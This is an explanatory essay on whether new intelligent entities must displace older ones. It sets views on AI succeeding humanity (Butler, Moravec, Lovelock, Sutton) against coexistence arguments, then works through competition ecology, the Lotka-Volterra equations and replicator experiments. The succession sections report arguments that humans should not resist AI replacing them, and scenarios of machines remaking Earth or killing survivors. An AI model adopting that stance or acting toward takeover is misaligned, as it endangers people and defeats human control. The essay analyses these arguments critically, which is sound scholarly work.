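# Must new intelligent entities displace the old ones, or can they coexist?

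## What does it mean for a newcomer to displace an incumbent?

Biologists have long studied what happens to older forms of life when new ones arrive. Some die out, some retreat to a small part of their former range, many carry on, and a few end up living inside the newcomer. Since the nineteenth century, writers have asked a similar question about what would happen to people if they built machines that eventually thought better than they do. Some expect the machines to replace humanity or rule it. Others expect humanity to persist, either alongside the machines or as part of something larger that contains both.

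The incumbents are the entities already present, and the newcomer is the new kind that arrives among them. Displacement means that an incumbent loses its existence, its numbers or its position because of the newcomer, and coexistence means that both last. Each term covers very different outcomes. A bird species that dies out and a weaver who loses his customers to a factory are both displaced, while a cow and a neighbour both coexist with a farmer. Much of the disagreement over AI arises because writers use one word for different losses.

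### The view that older forms persist

In *What Is Intelligence?*, a September 2025 conversation at the launch of Blaise Agüera y Arcas's book of the same title, the philosopher of technology Benjamin Bratton raised the familiar picture in which humans have had their run and something else takes over. Agüera y Arcas, a researcher and vice president at Google, rejected it, saying that older forms are "still there". Bacteria did not vanish when eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, from yeast to people) appeared. They gained new places to live, as other single-celled life later did in the guts of animals. He called the expectation of replacement "dominance-hierarchy thinking", which treats relations between whole species like a fight between two monkeys over a mate.

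This rests on the claim that complex things arise by combining simpler ones. Making a spear requires a stone point and a stick, and the first complex cell required simpler cells that could join. The new therefore contains the old. It follows that the parts had to exist first, but not that they continue to exist separately afterwards. A toolmaker who has learned to make spears, for example, may never again carry a loose stone point.

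Agüera y Arcas also grants that the history of life includes die-offs and collapses, so his claim is about the general pattern. Whether the fossil record supports it is an empirical question. He agreed with Bratton's suggestion that humans would persist as part of a larger complexity that they help to start. This is coexistence under particular conditions, which a person might reasonably want to know more about.

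### The view that newcomers take over

The idea that machines will succeed humans is older than computers. In June 1863, the English writer Samuel Butler published *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. He argued that people are creating their own successors, because usefulness to humans drives the development of machines as natural selection drives that of animals, and machines are constantly gaining power to regulate themselves. He predicted that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the Earth, and he ended the letter by demanding that people destroy every machine immediately.

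The roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) was more cheerful about the change in *Mind Children*. He wrote that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next without needing human bodies, and the human race will find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". He called this a genetic takeover, a term that *Memetic Takeover* traces to a 1982 book by A. G. Cairns-Smith, who held that the planet had already been through several takeovers.

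James Lovelock proposed the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable. In his book *Novacene* (2019), which he adapted as *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* in Nautilus (2020), he predicted electronic beings that design themselves and think thousands of times faster than people. He expected no war, because at first these beings will need humans and other organic life to keep the planet cool. He thought they would regard people much as people regard plants, and that the new epoch would end nearly four billion years of biological life. Electronic life needs neither oxygen nor water, however, and Euronews (2019), in its account of the book, describes cyborgs that might later remake the Earth to suit themselves and leave it lethal to humans. Lovelock compared humanity's part to that of the photosynthesizers, which set the scene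 for the next stage of evolution, but the comparison is odd because photosynthesizers are still everywhere.

Among living scientists a prominent voice for succession is Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial, error and reward). In a talk in July 2023 he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", remarks that Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes. He later gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

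1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view from which to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.

Sutton argues in four steps that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans. The first step is meant to rule out a collective decision to stop it. The conclusion depends mostly on the fourth step, which is an assertion about power. The four steps don't imply human extinction without a further premise about what the powerful do with everyone else.

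Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes a 2023 session in Toronto where Sutton and Agüera y Arcas shared a stage. Sutton argued that people might treat some AI systems as citizens instead of tools, and that the two could collaborate in peace even where their goals differ. Agüera y Arcas objected to talk of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, saying he saw "virtually zero instances" of this in the historical record. Sutton replied that he too was looking for ways to avoid dominance. The two men therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Sutton tells people not to resist succession, but he does not picture it as a conquest. Still, according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea that AI should succeed humanity has gained momentum in recent years, and even those advocates who oppose any harm to people leave room for a digital species to take humanity's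 place.

Butler's letter can be cited for both displacement and coexistence. In the same letter, he says that humans will become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and that they will probably be better off for it. He expects machines to treat people kindly because they will depend on people to feed the engines, repair them and build new ones. If humanity died out, the machines would fare as badly as people would without animals. But this dependence would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which Butler thought was a remote prospect. He also considers slaughtering sheep compatible with treating them kindly, so the kindness he predicts offers limited reassurance. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the economists Lo and Zhao (2026) start from Butler's line about kindness and find that dependence favours helpful machines only under certain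 conditions, which can cease to hold.

### Six things that can happen to an incumbent

An incumbent that meets a newcomer can end up in at least six conditions, so the labels "replaced" and "still there" are too coarse to sort these predictions.

1. Extinction. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand around the thirteenth century, and within a couple of hundred years they had hunted the moa, a group of large flightless birds, out of existence.
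2. Survival in a refuge. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile, once lived across mainland New Zealand. After people and rats arrived it held on only on offshore islands.
3. Survival with lost position. Butler imagined that watches might one day drive clocks to extinction. Clocks still hang on walls and in towers, but most people now get the time from a phone.
4. Subordination. Horses live among humans in large numbers, and humans decide what they eat, where they go and which of them breed.
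5. Absorption into a larger unit. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that once lived freely. They can no longer live outside a cell.
6. Growth. The microbes that digest wood inside a termite have a home, and a steady supply of food, that did not exist before there were termites.

These conditions overlap. Cattle number well over a billion, far more than their wild ancestor, the aurochs, ever did. But they are also about as subordinate as an animal can be, and the aurochs has been extinct since 1627. An incumbent can also pass through several conditions in turn. For example, Lovelock's humans would go from a peaceful retirement to something much worse.

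Agüera y Arcas expects absorption and growth. Butler expects subordination, at least while the machines still need tending. Moravec writes of a race swept away, which suggests extinction or something near it. Sutton's four steps support only a loss of position, although his 2023 remark goes further. Someone could accept Sutton's argument that humans will have less say and still agree with Agüera y Arcas that they will be around.

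### What exactly persists

A second ambiguity is what has to survive for an incumbent to count as surviving. It may be an individual, such as one person or one cell, or a lineage, which is a line of descent whose members inherit traits from one another. It may also be a kind, such as bacteria or mammals, which usually includes many lineages. Or it may be the position of being the most common, the strongest, or the one who decides.

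Suppose one strain of a bacterium has lived in a hospital ward for years, and a second strain arrives that can withstand the antibiotic most of the patients are taking. The first strain dies out in one patient after another until none of it remains anywhere. Its lineage has then been wiped out, although there are still bacteria on the ward. If the first strain had survived in one patient who took no antibiotic, its lineage would have persisted and it would have lost only its position on the ward. Individual cells die and are replaced throughout, whichever strain prevails.

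Agüera y Arcas's examples are good evidence against a general law that newcomers eliminate older kinds, but they offer much less reassurance about any particular species. Bacteria are one of the broadest kinds that biologists recognise, and a kind that broad can lose many lineages and still survive. Humanity is a single species, so the fair comparison is with one species or strain of bacterium, and we can infer little about how often those last from the persistence of bacteria in general.

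Writers who welcome succession use the same freedom in the opposite direction, by choosing a lineage that includes the machines. Moravec thinks human culture will continue after human genes are gone. Lovelock calls the cyborgs our offspring. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AI systems as part of humanity, and so whether to feel pride or horror. By that definition, the complete disappearance of biological humans could count as a kind of survival. But the definition doesn't change what happens to any individual, and a person who hopes her grandchildren will live out their lives is concerned with individuals, so the survival of culture doesn't address her concern.

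### Domination and replacement are different predictions

A dominance hierarchy is a ranking among members of a social group that settles who gets food, mates or space. In a flock of hens, each bird learns which others it may peck and which may peck it. The lowest hen eats last and gets the worst perch, but she normally survives and stays in the flock. The ranking also spares all the hens a fight over every handful of grain. Animals sometimes kill a rival or drive it away, but the loser usually stays in the group at a lower rank.

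Anyone who reasons from hierarchies to AI should therefore predict that humans will survive lower in the hierarchy, like Butler's horses and dogs. The phrase "dominance-hierarchy thinking" fits that prediction much better than it fits a prediction of extinction. Even the monkey that loses the fight goes on living. If he never finds a mate, his lineage ends with him, so what he loses again depends on whether one considers the individual or the lineage.

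One species can drive another extinct without competing with it for dominance. The settlers who ate the last moa did so because they were hungry. The moa's extinction also counts against the remark in Toronto that smarter beings have almost never exterminated less smart ones. The cyborgs in Lovelock's later stage would have no interest in ruling humans either, but they would rearrange the planet for their own convenience, which could leave people without the oxygen they need. An argument that AI will have no drive to dominate therefore wouldn't rule out human extinction of this kind. Nor would AI dominance by itself mean that anyone dies.

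### Copying, selection and niches

Biologists use a few basic terms to describe when a newcomer displaces an incumbent completely. A replicator is something that produces copies of itself, alone or with help, and whose copies pass on their differences. Genes, strands of RNA (a chemical relative of DNA) and some computer programs are replicators. In the 1940s, as Agüera y Arcas (2025) recounts, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out what an organism needs to replicate. It needs instructions for building itself, machinery that reads and follows them, and a way to copy them for the next generation. In living cells, DNA holds the instructions, and ribosomes, tiny structures that assemble proteins, do the building. Offspring resemble their parents because they receive the same instructions, and this resemblance is called heredity. A copying error, or mutation, changes the instructions and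 therefore what the machinery builds, which is one source of variation.

Selection occurs when some variants leave more copies than others because of traits the copies inherit. Nobody has to choose among them, and the variants don't have to want anything.

Fitness is roughly the number of copies a variant leaves on average, and it depends on the variant's surroundings. Suppose that on the hospital ward, with the antibiotic present, each cell of the old strain leaves an average of 0.5 descendants per generation and each cell of the resistant strain leaves 1.5. After ten generations, a thousand old cells and a single resistant one will have become about one old cell (1,000 × 0.5¹⁰) and 58 resistant ones (1.5¹⁰). Resistance often makes a bacterium reproduce more slowly when the drug is absent, so suppose that without it the old strain leaves 2 descendants per cell and the resistant strain 1.8.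 Starting from equal numbers, the old strain outnumbers the resistant one by nearly three to one after ten generations, even though the resistant strain has multiplied more than 350 times over. The resistant strain's share of the population has shrunk, but its numbers could keep growing as long as there was room and food for both.

A population's niche is the set of resources and conditions it lives on. The two strains use the same sugars at the same temperature in the same throats, so their niches are almost identical, and there is never enough room and food for both indefinitely. A termite and the microbes in its gut share a body but have different niches, and the termite's meals also feed the microbes.

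Writers disagree about how far these terms apply to machines. Lo and Zhao regard families of AI models as true replicators, which multiply as companies deploy them, vary through training, and compete for computing power, capital and attention. Sutton told Patel that the future may be quite different. He said that plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI systems are designed and may design other AI systems without any copying. If he is right, heredity and selection will describe such machines less well than they describe bacteria. The machines would still use electricity and land, which others also want to use.

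## When does one competitor drive another out?

Two populations that need the same resource sometimes share it permanently, and sometimes one ends up with all of it. Ecologists have studied when each happens for about a century, usually starting from the competitive exclusion principle, which holds that two populations cannot coexist indefinitely if they depend on the same limiting resources. A resource is limiting if more of it would support more of the population. One population will have some advantage, perhaps a slight one, and will eventually eliminate the other. Displacement here means that the losing population dies out, but only where the two compete.

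The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell proposed the idea early in the twentieth century, while explaining where the chestnut-backed chickadee, a small bird, lives. But many biologists name it after Georgy Gause, a Russian biologist who tested it on microbes in the 1930s.

### Gause's experiments

In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), Gause described keeping two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that swim and eat bacteria, in one tube. He put 20 *P. aurelia* and 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* into five cubic centimetres of salt solution, with a measured dose of bacteria that could not multiply there. Every day he spun the tube in a centrifuge so that the animals sank, drew off the old liquid, and poured in fresh liquid with a new dose of food. He followed 21 tubes for 25 days, some with one species and some with both.

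When *Paramecium aurelia* and *P. caudatum* were grown separately, each population rose to a steady level and stayed near it. When they were grown together, both populations increased for about eight days, until they were eating all the food. After that, *P. aurelia* increased and *P. caudatum* declined. In further experiments, one species always displaced the other entirely.

Gause repeated the test with less food and a liquid that suited the animals better. Grown alone, *P. aurelia* reached 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* 64. The same food supported both, so he calculated that a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. By the fifth day, a mixed tube held about 25 units of *P. caudatum* and 65 of *P. aurelia*, which together ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia* would. All the food was being used, so one species could grow only if the other shrank.

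The outcome depended partly on how Gause counted the animals. Each day he removed a tenth of them, counted them and destroyed them, which freed some food for the rest. *P. aurelia* multiplied faster (1.12 new units per existing unit per day when food was plentiful, against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*), so each time it regained a little more than it had lost. Repeated daily, this eventually eliminated *P. caudatum*.

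The winner had the advantage only under some conditions. In *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934) found that *P. caudatum* does better when rapid feeding decides the contest, and *P. aurelia* does better when resistance to waste products decides it. In the earlier tubes, the bacteria that served as food had also been slowing *P. caudatum* down with their waste. Temperature can matter just as much. A Weber State University lecture describes a case in which a difference of about three degrees changed which of two species died out.

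*P. caudatum* fared much better with a third species, *P. bursaria*. Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, a textbook account of the experiments, explains that *P. caudatum* fed mainly on floating bacteria and *P. bursaria* mainly on yeast. The yeast settles at the bottom of the tube, so the two species fed largely in different places and both persisted.

Gause, in *The Principles of Biocoenology*, later described the same kind of coexistence between *P. bursaria* and *P. aurelia*. If he added too many of one species, the mixture usually returned to its previous proportions by itself. It did not return from every starting point, because *P. aurelia* was especially sensitive to the waste products of both species.

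These results come from experiments in a tube, where the animals had nowhere else to go. *P. caudatum* is still common in ponds. Gause expected related species to coexist in nature, each where it had the advantage, although he also knew of one crayfish species that had completely replaced another in the wild.

### The equations

In the 1920s the Italian mathematician Vito Volterra wrote down equations for two competing populations, and the American Alfred Lotka analysed them further soon afterwards. With the incumbent as population 1 and the newcomer as population 2, the Lotka-Volterra competition equations are:

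dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ × (K₁ − N₁ − α₁₂N₂) / K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ × (K₂ − N₂ − α₂₁N₁) / K₂

- N₁ and N₂ are the current numbers of incumbents and newcomers. dN₁/dt and dN₂/dt are the rates at which those numbers change.
- r₁ and r₂ are the growth rates, which show how fast each population multiplies when nothing holds it back.
- K₁ and K₂ are the carrying capacities. Each is the number that the place can support when the other population is absent.
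- α₁₂ and α₂₁ are the competition coefficients. α₁₂ is the effect of one newcomer on the incumbents, measured against the effect of one more incumbent. If it is 0.6, ten newcomers use up as much of the incumbents' room as six incumbents would. α₂₁ is the effect of one incumbent on the newcomers, measured in the same way.

The bracket divided by K₁ is the share of the incumbents' places that is still vacant. When this share is one half, the incumbents multiply at half their maximum rate. Their population stops growing when the share reaches zero and shrinks when it is negative.

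Gause used yeast to test whether the coefficients correspond to anything physical. He grew two kinds that stop growing when the alcohol they excrete becomes too strong. With some air available, the growth curves implied that a unit of *Schizosaccharomyces* held back *Saccharomyces* 1.25 times as much as a unit of *Saccharomyces* did. When he measured the alcohol directly, he found that *Schizosaccharomyces* also produced 1.25 times as much. With very little air the match was worse (3.05 from the growth curves, 2.08 from the alcohol), and he suspected other waste products. So the coefficients can describe a real mechanism, but their values apply only to a particular pair of species in particular conditions. They also include harm from causes other than taking the other species' food.

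### Four possible outcomes

To find out whether a population will be eliminated, it helps to ask what happens when only a few of its members are left. If newcomers have filled the place (N₂ = K₂) and only a handful of incumbents remain (N₁ is close to zero), the room left for incumbents is K₁ − α₁₂K₂. The handful will increase if this is positive, so the incumbents survive if K₁ > α₁₂K₂. Likewise, a few newcomers can get established among a full population of incumbents if K₂ > α₂₁K₁. Each condition can hold or fail, which gives four outcomes.

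| Can a few incumbents increase among newcomers? | Can a few newcomers increase among incumbents? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The newcomers eliminate the incumbents |
| Yes | No | The incumbents keep the newcomers out |
| Yes | Yes | Both persist |
| No | No | Whichever starts far enough ahead wins |

Where both persist, their final numbers follow from setting both growth rates to zero. This requires N₁ + α₁₂N₂ = K₁ and N₂ + α₂₁N₁ = K₂, which together give:

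N₁ = (K₁ − α₁₂K₂) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

N₂ = (K₂ − α₂₁K₁) / (1 − α₁₂α₂₁)

When neither competitor can increase from small numbers, arriving first protects the incumbents, but only while they remain numerous. A bad winter that kills most of them could let the newcomers establish themselves permanently. Gause described something similar on glass plates left under water, where certain species settled easily on a plate with few occupants but could barely settle on one with an established community.

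### A worked example

An incumbent with a carrying capacity of 1,000 can coexist with a newcomer with a carrying capacity of 800 if the newcomer's effect on the incumbent is 0.6 and the incumbent's effect on the newcomer is 0.5. A few incumbents could increase among 800 newcomers, because 1,000 is more than 0.6 × 800 = 480. A few newcomers could increase among 1,000 incumbents, because 800 is more than 0.5 × 1,000 = 500. The populations settle at (1,000 − 480) / 0.7, or about 743 incumbents, and (800 − 500) / 0.7, or about 429 newcomers. The newcomers displace about a quarter of the incumbents but do not drive them to extinction.

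If the newcomer becomes more productive while everything else stays the same, fewer incumbents remain. There are 400 left at a K₂ of 1,200 and about 57 at 1,600. The incumbents survive only while K₂ stays below 1,000 / 0.6, or about 1,667. Beyond that point there are enough newcomers to eliminate them, even though each newcomer still does less harm to the incumbents than one more incumbent would.

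When K₂ is 10,000, the incumbent survives only if the newcomer's effect on it is below 0.1 (1,000 / 10,000). With an effect of 0.05, about 513 incumbents would persist beside 9,744 newcomers. The larger the gap in productivity, the less the two can overlap in what they need and still coexist.

This lesson depends on how the newcomer reaches its high carrying capacity. If it reaches 10,000 by taking more of the supplies that incumbents use, α₁₂ can stay at 0.6, and a full population of newcomers takes the same amount as 6,000 incumbents would. But if it reaches 10,000 because each newcomer needs much less, α₁₂ falls as K₂ rises, and the total burden α₁₂K₂ may hardly change. The effect of a very efficient newcomer therefore depends on what it does with the savings. If a factory halves the electricity it needs per product but makes ten times as many products, it uses five times as much electricity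 as before.

The growth rates r₁ and r₂ do not appear in the conditions for survival. They affect how quickly the populations approach the outcome, and in the no-no case they can also affect which one wins. In Gause's tubes, however, *P. aurelia* won because it bred faster. On food use alone the contest was almost exactly a tie, since 1.64 × 64 is 105, the carrying capacity of *P. aurelia*. The daily removal of a tenth of the animals decided the contest, because *P. aurelia* made up its losses sooner. Fast reproduction therefore helps most when something keeps killing members of both populations, a factor the equations as written leave out.

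### How different do competitors have to be?

The exclusion principle is hard to test because, whenever two species persist together, an ecologist can say that their niches must have differed in some way that nobody had noticed. *Coexistence via Resource Partitioning Fails to Generate an Increase in Community Function* is about two such species, a *Paramecium* and another single-celled hunter called *Colpidium*. Both were fed a single species of bacterium, and they coexisted for the length of the experiment. The title attributes this to a division of the food, which may well be right.

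The ecologist Peter Chesson made the question more useful by asking how large the differences between two competitors must be to offset the advantage that one has over the other. The differences are large enough if each population can increase when it is rare and the other is at its usual level. An experimenter can test this without first identifying either population's niche. *Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) states Chesson's conditions as a₁₁ > a₂₁ and a₂₂ > a₁₂, where each a is the effect of one individual on a population's growth. Here a₂₁ is the effect of an incumbent on the newcomers, and a₁₁ is its effect on other incumbents. Each population must therefore hold back its own growth more than it holds back the other's. These are the two survival conditions from the Lotka-Volterra model in different notation.

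Some algebra separates the overlap between the two populations from the difference in their strength. Let ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁), which measures how far their niches overlap. Let f = (K₂/K₁) × √(α₁₂/α₂₁), which measures how strong a competitor the newcomer is compared with the incumbent. Chesson's followers call this a fitness difference, although it is not a count of offspring. Both populations persist if

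ρ < f < 1/ρ.

In the worked example, ρ is about 0.55, so both competitors survive if f is between 0.55 and 1.83. Here f is 0.88, so they coexist. If K₂ rises to 10,000, f rises to about 11 and the newcomer drives out the incumbent. When the competitors don't overlap, ρ is zero and they can coexist however much they differ in strength. As ρ approaches 1, the range of f that allows coexistence shrinks to a single point, and the slightest advantage is enough for one to drive out the other.

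A small niche difference may protect a population against a slightly stronger competitor but not against a much stronger one. For instance, machines don't eat food, but they might still compete with humans for the farmland and electricity used to produce it. How much this matters depends on how much better the machines are at getting those resources.

### The paradox of the plankton

Phytoplankton are drifting microbes that live by photosynthesis. Dozens of species can share the same well-mixed lake water, and all of them need light and much the same few nutrients. Under the exclusion principle, a few species should eliminate the rest if conditions are steady, but this doesn't seem to happen. In 1961 the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson called this the paradox of the plankton.

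Hutchinson's main explanation, as Stevenson quotes it, was "a permanent failure to achieve equilibrium". Exclusion takes time, and if the seasons change the lake before the leading species has eliminated its rivals, another species may take the lead, and then another. This prevents exclusion best when the environment changes at about the same pace as exclusion happens. If the environment changes much more slowly, the leading species has time to eliminate its rivals.

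Stevenson tested the idea with simulated foragers on a 50-by-50 grid, where food grows back after the foragers eat it. The species differed only in how readily they bred. In a permanent summer, he introduced ten fast breeders into a population of 100 slow ones. The fast breeders eliminated the slow ones in all ten runs, after an average of 654 generations. When he added winters, he found conditions in which both could persist. The slow breeders entered winter with stored food, and the fast breeders recovered quickly in spring. In one version of winter, fast breeders living alone ate so much that they died out in all 110 runs, and the presence of slow breeders helped them.

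But the conditions that allowed coexistence were narrow, and changing the length of the seasons or the breeding rate could end it. A fluctuation also has to favour the two populations at different times. If winter kills half of each, their proportions are the same in spring and competition continues as before. Gause's daily removals were also a regular disturbance, but they sped up the exclusion of *P. caudatum*.

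Bad weather or predators may also keep populations below the level at which food runs short for much of the time. *The Controversy over Interspecific Competition* (Schoener, 1982) described a dispute over how common strong competition is in nature. The ecologist John Wiens had argued in 1977 that it is intermittent for many species, perhaps even rare. If he was right, many wild species live together without facing the sustained competition that Gause created in his tubes. But this protection lasts only while something keeps the stronger competitor's numbers down. A newcomer that can store food, heat its home and kill its predators would remove much of that protection.

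### When the newcomer can change the rules

The equations treat the carrying capacities as fixed, but a newcomer may be able to change them. A farmer who drains a marsh to grow wheat wipes out the frogs without competing with them for food. In the worked example, the 1,000 incumbents persist beside a newcomer with a capacity of 800. If the newcomers then alter the place so that it can support only 450 incumbents, the incumbents die out even if the competition coefficients stay the same, because 450 is less than 0.6 × 800 = 480. When a newcomer remakes its surroundings to suit itself, a model that assumes fixed niches usually overestimates the incumbent's chances. It underestimates them if the changes happen to suit the incumbent, as a termite's gut suits its microbes, or if the incumbent can switch to something the newcomer doesn't need.

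The coefficients can also change over time. In the first days of Gause's mixed cultures, *P. caudatum* grew better with *P. aurelia* than alone, apparently because the extra feeders brought the density of bacteria closer to the level that suited it. The coefficient for the effect of *P. aurelia* on *P. caudatum* was about −1, with the negative sign indicating a benefit. As food ran short the effect became harmful, and Gause used 0.61 in his calculations from then on. Peaceful coexistence early on is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once the newcomer is using all the resources it can reach.

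Incumbents can change as well. *Evolution of One Species Increases Resistance to Invasion* describes a laboratory community of yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, in which the evolution of one resident made the community harder for outside bacteria to invade. The experimenters compared the original strains with descendants up to 4,000 generations later, tracking each contest for seven days. Assuming fixed competition coefficients would have understated the residents' chances. But if a newcomer can redesign itself within months and the incumbents need decades for a single generation, the same assumption would probably overstate the incumbents' chances, unless the newcomer's new designs happen to need less of what the incumbents use.

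The equations leave out planning. Newcomers eat and multiply for as long as there is room, however few incumbents are left. People, by contrast, have cleared rats from islands to save the tuatara, which a model of mindless competition would not predict. Foresight can also make things worse for an incumbent. Coexistence in the model depends on a rare population being able to recover, and a newcomer that regarded the survivors as a future threat could kill them before they recovered. Leaving out planning could therefore bias the model for or against coexistence, depending on what the planner wants.

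The model also leaves out agreements. Two farmers who need the same river can agree to take water on alternate days, so that neither uses up the other's share. Where such rules hold, exclusion is less likely than the equations predict. Trade can also give even very unequal parties a reason to keep each other around. But a farmer who can divert the whole river to their own land has much less need to keep to the agreement.

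## Do faster copiers always eliminate slower ones?

The Lotka-Volterra equations assume that, while there is room, twice as many individuals leave twice as many offspring. This fits bacteria, but not everything that copies itself. Some molecules multiply less readily as they become common, and others barely multiply until they are common. Whether a faster copier eliminates a slower one therefore depends on how the copying works, and even a much faster copier can fail to get started.

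### A growth law for copying

The biologist Eörs Szathmáry used a simple growth law to sort these cases, first with Gladkikh in 1989 and then with John Maynard Smith in 1997. A type of replicator produces new copies at the rate kxᵖ, where x is the amount already present and k, the rate constant, measures how fast it copies. The exponent p describes how production responds when the type becomes more common. Doubling the amount doubles production if p is 1 and quadruples it if p is 2.

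Where room is limited, something has to remove old copies as new ones appear. If the total is fixed and every type loses the same fraction φ per unit of time, each type changes as

dx/dt = kxᵖ − φx.

*The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) credits this version to Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster. If x is a type's share of the total, all the shares add up to 1, so φ equals the combined production of all the types. Dividing by x gives the growth per existing copy, kxᵖ⁻¹ − φ. Since φ is the same for every type, a type gains on its rivals whenever its kxᵖ⁻¹ is larger than theirs.

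### Copies that work alone

When p is 1, the comparison depends only on k, not on how common each type is. *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* describes the mechanism, in which a single component uses raw material to copy itself without help from others of its kind.

Suppose a newcomer with a k of 2 starts at 1% of the population, against an incumbent with a k of 1. The ratio of newcomers to incumbents grows by a factor of about 2.72 in each unit of time, so the newcomer has 60% of the population after five units and more than 99.5% after ten. A newcomer with a k of 1.01 would take a hundred times as long to reach the same shares. In both cases the slower type eventually goes extinct, which is another example of competitive exclusion.

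### Copies that stick together

Strands of RNA and DNA can behave differently. To copy a strand, building blocks line up along it and form a new strand, which then stays stuck to the old one. Neither can be copied until they separate. Cells have enzymes to help with copying, but the first replicators on Earth had none.

Two single strands have to meet to pair up, so pairing happens at a rate proportional to the square of the number of single strands. Pairs separate at a rate proportional to the number of pairs. When these rates balance, quadrupling the number of pairs only doubles the number of single strands. If nearly all the strands are in pairs, the number of single strands, and with it the rate of copying, grows as the square root of the total, which gives p = 1/2.

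Growth per copy is then k/√x, where k is a type's rate constant and x is its share, so it falls as the type becomes common. With rate constants of 2 and 1, the two types settle at shares of 80% and 20%, where their growth per copy is equal (2/√0.8 and 1/√0.2 are both about 2.24). If the slower type falls to 1%, its growth per copy rises to 10 while the faster type's is only about 2, so the slower type recovers. This happens because strands stick mainly to their own kind. If they stuck equally well to every kind, a common type would slow its rivals' growth as much as its own.

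For any p below 1, the ratio of the two shares settles at (k₁/k₂) raised to the power 1/(1 − p). Every type persists, but the slower ones may be very rare. At p = 1/2, a type that copies ten times as fast ends up a hundred times as common, and one that copies a thousand times as fast ends up a million times as common. At p = 0.9, copying twice as fast makes a type 1,024 times as common. A real population may well be too small to include any members of a type whose share is one in a million.

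Biologists have called this outcome the "survival of everybody". Kovács and colleagues argue that the name is overstated, because the outcome depends on a flaw in the equation. As x approaches zero, the growth per copy, k/√x, approaches infinity, so a vanishing type can always recover. In reality, once a type is so rare that its strands hardly ever meet, its growth per copy levels off at a maximum, and becoming rarer no longer helps it recover.

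They therefore tracked single and paired strands separately in their model. A type persists only if its maximum growth rate exceeds the rate at which the system washes strands away, which limits how many types can coexist. Allowing a larger total population lets more types coexist, because crowding increases pairing. Supplying more raw material usually reduces the number of types, because copying stops being the bottleneck and the type whose pairs separate fastest eventually excludes all the others.

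The most serious threat to this coexistence is a newcomer that avoids the pairing problem. Kovács and colleagues simulated ten types with maximum growth rates between 1.24 and 2.59, then changed the type whose rate was 2.00 so that its free strands no longer paired up with one another. Its growth became exponential (p = 1), which fixed the washout rate at 2.00. Four of the other nine types had lower maximum rates, so they could not persist. The other five could, but whenever the total population was allowed to increase, the whole increase came from the exponential type. The five kept their numbers but became a steadily smaller share of the population, and chance could then eliminate them.

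Paczkó, Szathmáry and Szilágyi (2024), in *Stochastic parabolic growth promotes coexistence and a relaxed error threshold*, report that square-root growth favours coexistence in RNA-like populations even when the model includes random events. But this kind of coexistence is safest when every competitor's growth is limited in this way.

### Copies that need each other

An exponent of 2 arises when copying takes two members of the same kind. For example, an RNA strand may carry the gene for an enzyme that copies RNA. One strand supplies the enzyme and another serves as the template, so doubling the number of strands doubles both the enzyme and the templates, which quadruples production. Animals that must find a mate have similar difficulty reproducing when they are very rare.

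When growth per copy is kx, where k is copying speed and x is share of the population, being common is an advantage. Suppose a newcomer copies ten times as fast as the incumbent but starts at 1% of the population. Its growth per copy is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, against the incumbent's 1 × 0.99 = 0.99, so it dies out. It would also die out if it started at 9% (0.90 against 0.91), but it would win if it started at 10% (1.0 against 0.9).

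The type that is already common usually wins, unless the newcomer copies itself fast enough to make up for its small numbers. The incumbent has less protection if the population is divided into separate compartments. Ten newcomers alone in a pond are its whole population, and they can multiply there before they meet the incumbents.

### Spiegelman's shrinking RNA

In the 1960s the American biologist Sol Spiegelman observed selection acting on RNA outside living cells. He used the RNA of Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The National Library of Medicine's *RNA Replicase and Spiegelman's "Little Monster," 1961-1969* describes how he added viral RNA to a tube of enzyme and building blocks, let it replicate, and moved a little of the product to a fresh tube. After fifteen transfers in 1965, almost none of the original RNA remained, and the laboratory-made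 RNA could still produce viruses.

Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman (1967), in *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule*, used the method to study evolution, timing the transfers to favour the strands that finished copying first. A strand in the tube didn't need to infect a bacterium or carry the gene for replicase, since the experimenters supplied the enzyme. Strands that had lost the sequences for these functions were shorter and finished copying sooner. After 74 transfers, the RNA had lost 83% of its original length and could no longer produce viruses. Defrancesco, in *Evolution at Warp Speed*, describes what was left as a miniature version of the viral genome that copied itself extremely efficiently.

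This is close to the p = 1 case. The fast copiers completely displaced the full-length RNA by discarding abilities that the virus would need anywhere else. Their advantage was narrow, since it depended on someone else keeping the tube stocked, but it was enough to eliminate the original there.

### An RNA that became five

In *Evolutionary transition from a single RNA replicator to a multiple replicator network*, Mizuuchi, Furubayashi and Ichihashi (2022) changed one important condition by using RNA that carried the gene for its own replicase. They supplied the machinery that turns the gene into an enzyme, put the mixture into microscopic water droplets in oil, and kept it at 37 °C for five hours. Then they diluted the droplets fivefold with fresh ones and stirred hard, so that droplets merged and split. They and their colleagues did this 240 times, starting from a single kind of RNA.

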